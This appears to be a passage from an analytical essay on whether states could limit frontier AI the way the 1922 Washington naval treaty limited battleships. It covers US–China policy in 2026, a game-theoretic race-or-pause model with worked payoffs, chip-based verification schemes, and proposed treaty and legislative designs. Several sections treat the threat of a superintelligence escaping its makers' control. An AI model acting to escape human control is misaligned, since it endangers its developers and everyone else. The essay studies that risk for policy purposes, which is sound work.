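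If the follower puts its own chance at 45 per cent, it will want at least 35. The leader still wants 70, so they cannot both be satisfied. Rivals in AI will probably disagree about who is ahead because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

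The two countries would also need a way to divide the gains. In 1922 the powers could divide naval strength by a ratio because a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one was still worth having. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, coming second would be worth little, whatever ratio had been agreed. The leader would have to promise a share of the benefits or of control, and the follower would have to trust it to keep that promise after it had won. This problem is the best reason to think that a decisive technology is different in kind from a very useful one.

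The United States had the largest naval building programme in 1921, yet it proposed that all the naval powers, itself included, abandon their new ships. But President Harding doubted that Congress would pay for the American ships, so the United States might never have had the lead it offered to give up.

### The missing tonnage

Some opponents of limits on AI cite the Washington treaty as a warning. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, supports talks between the US and Chinese governments but opposes any binding agreement. It makes two arguments that are easy to confuse, one about verification and one about value.

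The verification argument is that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. The value argument is that if the United States restrained its companies, other countries would use the time to catch up with or overtake it. Even a perfectly verifiable agreement could allow this, for example by holding back the leader more than the follower.

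The naval treaty is weak evidence for the verification argument. R Street Institute blames difficult verification and easy defection for the failure of both the treaty and the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons programme. That explanation fits the biological convention, but Japan left the naval treaty openly, with two years' notice, and its rivals could easily count its battleships. The commentary's point about the cost of adapting to a treaty that others may leave is stronger, since Beatty had warned that the building holiday would ruin Britain's armament firms.

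It also overstates how little there is to measure. Daley notes that a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power, and cooling equipment, so it is fairly visible. Scharre and Lamberth had also suggested restricting large-scale computing, because inspectors can track chips more easily than software, which a government could change as soon as the inspectors left. Computing power is an imperfect measure, but so was tonnage, under which a ton of an old battleship counted the same as a ton of a new one.

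The imperfection is more serious for AI because better training methods let developers get more from the same chips, and some models improve when given more computing time to answer a question, without further training. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements would let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on computing power would therefore need frequent revision and might eventually stop working.

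Both arguments affect how much checking a government needs. In the example of the two states with equal fleets, a modest chance of detection made it not worthwhile to cheat with a merely useful ship, but the chance had to be near certain for a decisive one. The lack of a good measure for AI therefore matters far more if AI is decisive than if it is only very useful, in which case a rough measure might be enough.

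### What American leaders say and do

President Donald Trump has come close to stating the first step of the argument. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that the next day Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and argued that a slowdown would squander the lead over China. In the terms Scharre and Lamberth use, he sees great value and little horror in AI, the least promising combination for a limit.

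By November he sounded more flexible. He said in a television interview that he did not mind guardrails but did not want regulations to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, in Shenzhen, he again warned that regulation could stifle the industry. Days earlier, his government had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

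Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, twice that autumn. Before their Washington summit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Ben Berkowitz of Axios pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said what would count as an incident.

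In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in one interview both that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

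| Measure, autumn 2026 | What it restricts | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | Nothing | None |
| Channel for AI incidents | Nothing | None |
| Human involvement in major military actions | One use of AI | Little or none |
| Tighter American chip controls | China's access to computing power | Meant to preserve it |

None of these measures would slow the leader down, as one would expect if the argument is right. The agreement on military decisions resembles the Root rules of 1922, which restricted how navies could use submarines after the powers had failed to limit the number of submarines. But two governments that distrusted each other would probably start with small steps like these even if neither thought AI decisive.

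American policy on chips fits the argument less well. The government had repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government convinced that AI would settle its contest with China would be unlikely to let China buy chips that help it compete. Bessent answered that the H200 was only a second-tier chip and that China had ordered few of them.

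The heads of the leading companies have been more willing than the president to slow down. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Both men believe AI is extremely powerful, which makes them both more worried about its dangers and more eager to have it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

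### Who pays for the lead

American companies are spending heavily to stay ahead. Basu describes a historic build-out of data centres, chip factories and power plants, and says it is one reason for Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

This spending shows that investors expect AI to be profitable, but AI could be profitable without deciding any contest between great powers. The spending matters more for the politics of a limit. In 1921 taxpayers paid for capital ships, so finance ministers had a strong reason to want a building holiday. A limit on frontier AI would save the American government little and could leave companies with data centres they could not fully use. Voters may supply some of the pressure for a limit that taxpayers supplied in 1921. According to ABC News, Americans in both parties were worried that data centres would take farmland and water and raise electricity bills, and many communities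 were trying to block them. Trump continued to support the data centres.

### Whether China is racing

Trump said in November that China had no restrictions of the kind he was being asked to accept. Rendall and colleagues, however, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", at least judging by what it says and does in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, who thinks that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain from it.

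Xi's public remarks are consistent with this. He said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control, and repeated the call in Shenzhen while Trump criticised regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a country that is behind has good reason to talk this way whatever its plans, because a limit might hold back the leader. China's reluctance to buy the H200 is also ambiguous. Bessent said that China was trying to build its own chip industry, which could reflect long-term ambition or just a wish not to depend on a rival.

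If the leading country believes AI is decisive, it can block an agreement alone, even if the other government does not share that belief. But if China is not racing, American leaders have overestimated how much it would gain by cheating, and better information could reduce their fear. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

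### Whether AI is decisive

AI could settle a contest between great powers by destroying one side's ability to retaliate. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could be used against it. The defender has the easier task, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. If Fearon is right, a country with much better AI might become richer and stronger than its rivals but still be unable to disarm them.

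The other route to dominance is growth. AI that helps build better AI might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of systems speeds up the creation of the next. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" unless there is an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

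Sceptics reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. A superintelligence could design a better submarine in an afternoon, but a shipyard would still need years to build it, which would give a rival time to respond. Others think that spies would steal the leader's advances before it could benefit from them. On either view, a lead in AI would be valuable but temporary, and Daley thinks limited monitoring could work under those conditions.

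Rendall and colleagues note that expert estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive have shortened quickly in recent years. In the 2023 survey, the experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and a few think it already does. A government deciding whether to accept a limit has to rely on predictions like these, even though they may be wrong.

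AI also does part of the work of developing AI, which matters more for an intelligence explosion. Coding agents now play a crucial role in building new systems, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of such an explosion.

Success at writing code does much less to answer Fearon or those who expect slow diffusion. A developer can test a new program on its own computers, without a shipyard or an opponent who is trying to make it fail. A coding task is like the anchored Ostfriesland in that success shows the attacker is powerful, but not how it would do against an enemy that could move and shoot back.

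### Falling and rising confidence

Confidence in the battleship had been falling for several years by the time the powers met in Washington. A minister who wanted to delay an expensive programme could cite Jutland, the U-boat campaign and the sinking of the Ostfriesland. Confidence in AI, by contrast, has risen, as experts have brought forward their estimates of when it will match human abilities.

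The British cabinet could hope that a delay would show it did not need the capital ships, but a government that puts off frontier AI in 2026 is more likely to learn that it should have started earlier, unless its rivals wait too. Scharre and Lamberth expected opinions of military AI to become more realistic as armed forces used it, so a conspicuous failure in war could still raise doubts about AI, as Jutland did about the battleship.

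For now, frontier AI resembles the aircraft of 1922 more than the battleship. Governments expected aircraft to improve, could not separate military aircraft from a promising civilian industry, and did not limit them.

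## The view that states could limit frontier AI even if it is decisive

The battleships and aircraft of 1922 were dangerous mainly to the enemy, and a navy that won a building race could control the ships it had built. But a superintelligence might not obey the country that built it, and could then ruin that country as well as its rivals. A government that believed this might prefer limits on AI to winning the race, even if it thought the technology would be decisive.

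*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument as a game between two states. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues are answering critics who accept that both countries might be better off if both stopped, but think that each would gain by carrying on. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper examines when two countries would stop together.

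### The nuclear precedent

States have already limited nuclear weapons, which they thought decisive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defences against each other's missiles, and in the START treaty of 1991 they agreed to cut their means of launching nuclear weapons, with detailed rules for checking compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that governments accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have found costly or intrusive, because they strongly believed that a nuclear war would be unacceptable. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more.

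The precedent is only partial. Both countries kept enough warheads to destroy each other, so neither gave up what made the weapons decisive, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prevent either from having it. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. The last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, as Shaw, Herzog and Potter note in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026).

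### Two states, racing or pausing

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses either to race for superintelligence or to pause. One state may win safely, the other may win safely, or the winner may lose control of its system, in which case both suffer. Four quantities affect the choice:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is zero when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
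- The cost of lost control, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. (It has nothing to do with the C that stood for the cost of battleships.) C can be greater than 1, because a country could lose more in a catastrophe than it could ever gain by winning.
- The technological uncertainty, σ, is higher when a head start or a burst of speed does less to settle who wins.

A state that races goes faster but runs a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses runs no such risk. When both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

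P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Let s be a state's chance of keeping control if it wins, which is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses, and let t be the same chance for its rival. The state can then expect:

Payoff = (chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races instead, its odds rise from even to about 4.5 to 1, so it wins 82 per cent of the time. But a risky win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40, so racing is worth 82 per cent of that, or 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 from pausing.

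If the rival is already racing, however, the state does better to race too. Its payoff is −0.03 if it races and −0.19 if it pauses, since pausing gives it an 18 per cent chance of a safe win and an 82 per cent chance of living with the rival's risky system. The table shows the same calculation with a smaller and a larger harm from lost control.

| One state's payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
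| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation in the first column Preemption. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. They call the second Trust, because each state wants to pause if and only if it expects the other to pause. In the third, Safe Harmony, each would pause even if the other raced.

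Their fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. With C still at 3 and a head start of Δ = 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states did the same. The leader now prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The pause therefore breaks down, although two equal states could have kept it.

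Daley expects the opposite, that the leading country would be the one to refuse. The disagreement comes from what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause.

### What counts as a pause

In the formulas, one state still wins when both pause, because pausing means that both proceed more slowly and with perfect safety. The leader keeps its good chance of coming first and gives up speed, which it hardly needs. Under a moratorium in the ordinary sense, it would have to give up the victory.

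Suppose instead that neither state builds a superintelligence during a pause, and that each keeps its present position, worth 0.5. A state that broke the agreement would have no competitor and could expect to eventually build a superintelligence at a 15 per cent risk, for a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. That is less than 0.5 once C is above 2.33. In the original model the threshold for equal states is 1.59, so a real stop is harder to keep but still possible. A leader like Daley's reluctant one, which valued its present position at only 0.2 because it expected to do much better by winning, would want to break the agreement unless C was above 4.33.

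Safe Harmony disappears. If the rival is racing, a state that really stops bears the same 15 per cent risk from the rival's system and has no chance of winning, so it does better to race however large C is. Fear of losing control could therefore keep two states in an agreement as long as both complied, but on these assumptions it would not lead either state to stop alone.

### More uncertainty and a smaller prize

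Roussel and colleagues' main results concern σ and W. The thresholds below are for equal states under their own definition of a pause.

| | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C of 1.59 or more | C of 8.86 or more |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C of 0.76 or more | C of 2.16 or more |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C of 0.81 or more | C of 5.91 or more |

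Doubling the uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 has a larger effect than lowering W to 0.7, especially on pausing alone. It cuts a state's chance of winning a race against a pausing rival from 82 to 68 per cent, so the state takes the same risk for a smaller gain. When W falls to 0.7, the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, so there is less reason to hurry.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, and σ only determines how much luck matters. A government that thought superintelligence might be impossible would also expect less from winning and have less to fear from losing control, and the model leaves out both effects. Even so, the model implies that a limit becomes harder to reach if developers are becoming surer of how to build such a system. The contest then depends less on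 luck, the thresholds rise, and a pause remains possible only if the fear of losing control grows.

### The 15 per cent and the two players

In surveys, the median expert puts the chance of human extinction from AI at around 5 per cent, while an older survey gave a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The 15 per cent is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, who chose a figure in between and acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

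Much depends on the estimated risk. Suppose a government accepts that racing would speed it up by the same amount but thinks the risk is only 5 per cent. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it would keep to a mutual pause only if C were above about 6.8. If it thinks the risk is 1 per cent, C has to be above about 38. Two governments could agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about a limit because one of them trusted its engineers to keep the risk low.

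The model's assumption at the other extreme, that a careful developer runs no risk, is harder to defend, because nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence and be certain of controlling it. If careful development is also dangerous, the model overstates what a state gains by continuing more slowly, and perhaps understates the case for stopping.

Roussel and colleagues justify using two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries. They expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They also treat each government as a single actor, though in the United States private companies do most of the building and the president faces elections. They include no option between racing and pausing, but suggest that continuing with more attention to safety might be the rational choice in some circumstances. Almost everything governments agreed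 on in 2026 was a measure of this third kind.

The game also has only one round. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer contest, a state would pause until it had more to gain from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. An agreement could then break down because safety work done during the pause had made further work less valuable.

### Cheating when the cheat is in danger too

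In the example of the two battle fleets, limits on a decisive weapon needed near-perfect verification. Limits on frontier AI could work with less if states fear losing control of it, because a state that cheated without being caught would still risk losing control of the AI it built.

Add to the model a chance q that the other state notices the cheating in time and races too. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, cheating stops paying at these values:

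| Cost of lost control | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| C = 0 | 72 per cent |
| C = 1 | 24 per cent |
| C above 1.59 | None |

In the last case a state would not cheat even if it were certain to get away with it. This is the strongest point in favour of a limit, since it would mean that a decisive technology could be limited without near-perfect inspection. But the table assumes that both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger and know that they do, and a government cannot see its rival's private estimate of the risk. At C = 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause too, and at C = 2 the threshold rises to about 79 per cent. Verification would still have to supply some of that confidence.

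*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of competing firms. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rivals' does, while progress by any of them adds to a danger that all share. When that danger is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe one another properly, they may prolong a race that none of them wants, because they end up in a war of attrition in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

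Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a second, tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which would confirm what the chip had been used for and could block forbidden uses. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply such a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new chips, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate they would have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one chip from a doctored batch of 1,000, and a more than 99 per cent chance with a batch of 5,000. Since the largest training runs need many thousands of chips, a government would find it hard to doctor enough of them unnoticed.

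Aarne and Petrie discuss gaps in the scheme. It would not cover chips already in stock or chips made in secret without the extra processor, so an international body would also have to register chip factories and data centres. A thief might need to break into only one device to steal a finished model.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Monitoring can also reveal who is winning. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams that could each go faster by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more enmity between them could increase the danger. To their surprise, it also increased when the teams knew more about one another's abilities, or even their own. A team that does not know its position has less reason to think that skimping further on safety will win the race.

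Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that better information lets rivals be more careful if they learn that they are far apart, but makes them more reckless if they learn that they are nearly level. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

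Armstrong and his co-authors treated a catastrophe as no worse than complete defeat by an enemy. Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption, so a pause can survive in their model even between bitter enemies. They still expect uncertainty about the size of the gap to help.

Finke puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at around seven months. Nobody knows whether that gap is large, because it depends on how quickly a lead turns into power. The safest inspection would confirm that a country was under the limit without revealing how good its models were. Checks built into chips might do this better than visits to laboratories, where inspectors would learn much more.

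### Two kinds of doubt

The British ministers of 1921 doubted that the battleship was worth its price, which made it easier to give up. With AI, many people doubt instead whether anyone could control a very powerful system. Both doubts make racing less attractive, but doubt about a weapon's value weakens the reason for a limit, while doubt about control strengthens it.

Suppose a government becomes sceptical of AI's value. It expects less from winning, so W falls, say from 1 to 0.7, and the threshold for a mutual pause drops from 1.59 to 0.81. That alone would make a limit easier to accept. But a system too weak to defeat a rival country is probably also too weak to overpower its makers, so C should fall as well. If C falls from 2 to 0.7, it is below the new threshold, and a pause that was worth keeping no longer is.

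A government that doubts whether AI can be controlled may still think it the most valuable technology. But it expects to gain less from winning the race to build AI, because it might not be able to use what it has won, and it has more reason to stop its rival's development as well as its own. The case for limiting a decisive AI depends on this doubt about control.

The doubts of 1921 were almost entirely about whether the battleship was still decisive. None of its critics feared that Britain would lose control of a ship such as HMS Hood. Britain's fear of submarines was slightly closer to the fear of losing control of AI, but Britain feared other countries' submarines, and France, which had little to fear from its own, would not give them up. With frontier AI, a shared danger of losing control would remove that obstacle, provided that both sides believed in it.

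A pause in AI would also serve a different purpose from the building holiday, which the British cabinet could use to find out whether battleships would still be useful. The pause would give researchers time to find out whether AI could be made safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the second doubt is spreading. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at the British government's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and several later set up institutes for testing AI. This is good evidence of public concern, but much weaker evidence of the value of C in the minds of the few people who would decide. President Trump's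 dismissal of an AI takeover as a hoax suggests that C is low for him.

Opponents of a limit still start from how valuable AI is. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they see as the reason the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it.

### How an agreement might end

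Finke, who wants a limit, has worked out how the signatories would know when to relax it, a detail that has been neglected. He assumes that China and NATO's members agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model. AI would keep improving under such a limit, but more slowly. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so a country that broke the agreement would mainly lose its reputation.

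None of the earlier treaties that Finke examined defined success. They mostly dealt with what happens when a country wants to leave. An agreement to limit AI would need more than that, because most of its supporters eventually want AI's benefits. But a good test of whether the danger has passed is hard to write. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the time preparing for the day the agreement ended. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide. A few years without accidents would show little about the more powerful systems to come.

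Finke therefore recommends postponing the test. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for raising it. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The Washington treaty required two years' notice when a capital ship took about three years to build. In both cases, the other parties have some time to respond before the departing country can gain much.

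Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outside country could catch up, and he cites the relative success of the naval treaty in support. The example does not fit, because any of the five naval powers could end that treaty without giving a reason, and Japan did.

He set out his plan in a paper written in July 2026 for an academic workshop, and no government has proposed it. But it is a design for a binding limit, with a number that could be written into a treaty.

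### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Shaw and colleagues doubt that a treaty of the old kind would suit AI, because AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through objects that inspectors can count. They advocate "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology becomes a weapon or spreads too far to restrict. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 experts from governments, laboratories and AI companies to Pacific Grove in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers then published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and that developers must help anticipate risks.

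The principles are not binding, and they concern the use of AI in nuclear and biological matters rather than how powerful it may become. Several leading companies and some states have endorsed continuing the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. Formal diplomacy has done no better. At the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft and then failed to agree on a final document.

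Governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds "verification" to a list of matters that need urgent results.

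The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, warnings about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down the models under their control, even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". These promises directly address loss of control, a problem the naval powers never had to address. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that they contain no shared limits on risk. A company could keep all of them and still train a model of any size.

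Stanciuc also reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. The signatories therefore include neither of the two states in Roussel and colleagues' model. An equivalent naval treaty would have been signed by several shipyards but not by Britain or the United States.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request, urging countries at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a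 year* (2026).

The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify the risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. In the same speech he called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons but only a framework for frontier AI. He cannot impose either, and China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution.

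American policy was still mostly voluntary. In September Trump had gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Some members of Congress wanted more, and on 19 November three House members released an outline for a bipartisan safety law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

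The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding safety standards. Neither bill had become law by 4 December.

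The companies have mixed wishes about limits. In October, a month after Anthropic's chief executive announced a precautionary slowdown, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. A firm can fear losing control of AI and still want to keep its freedom to compete, as in *Racing to Ruin*.

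Of these measures, the SAFE AI Act comes nearest to a binding limit, because a government could enforce it and it concerns capability itself. But the Act would only let officials set a limit, not set one itself, and it would apply to only one side of the race. It would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as the lead over China that Finke estimates. To use the power, an American government would have to persuade China to accept something similar, or believe, like the leader in Subversion, that it could slow down and still win.
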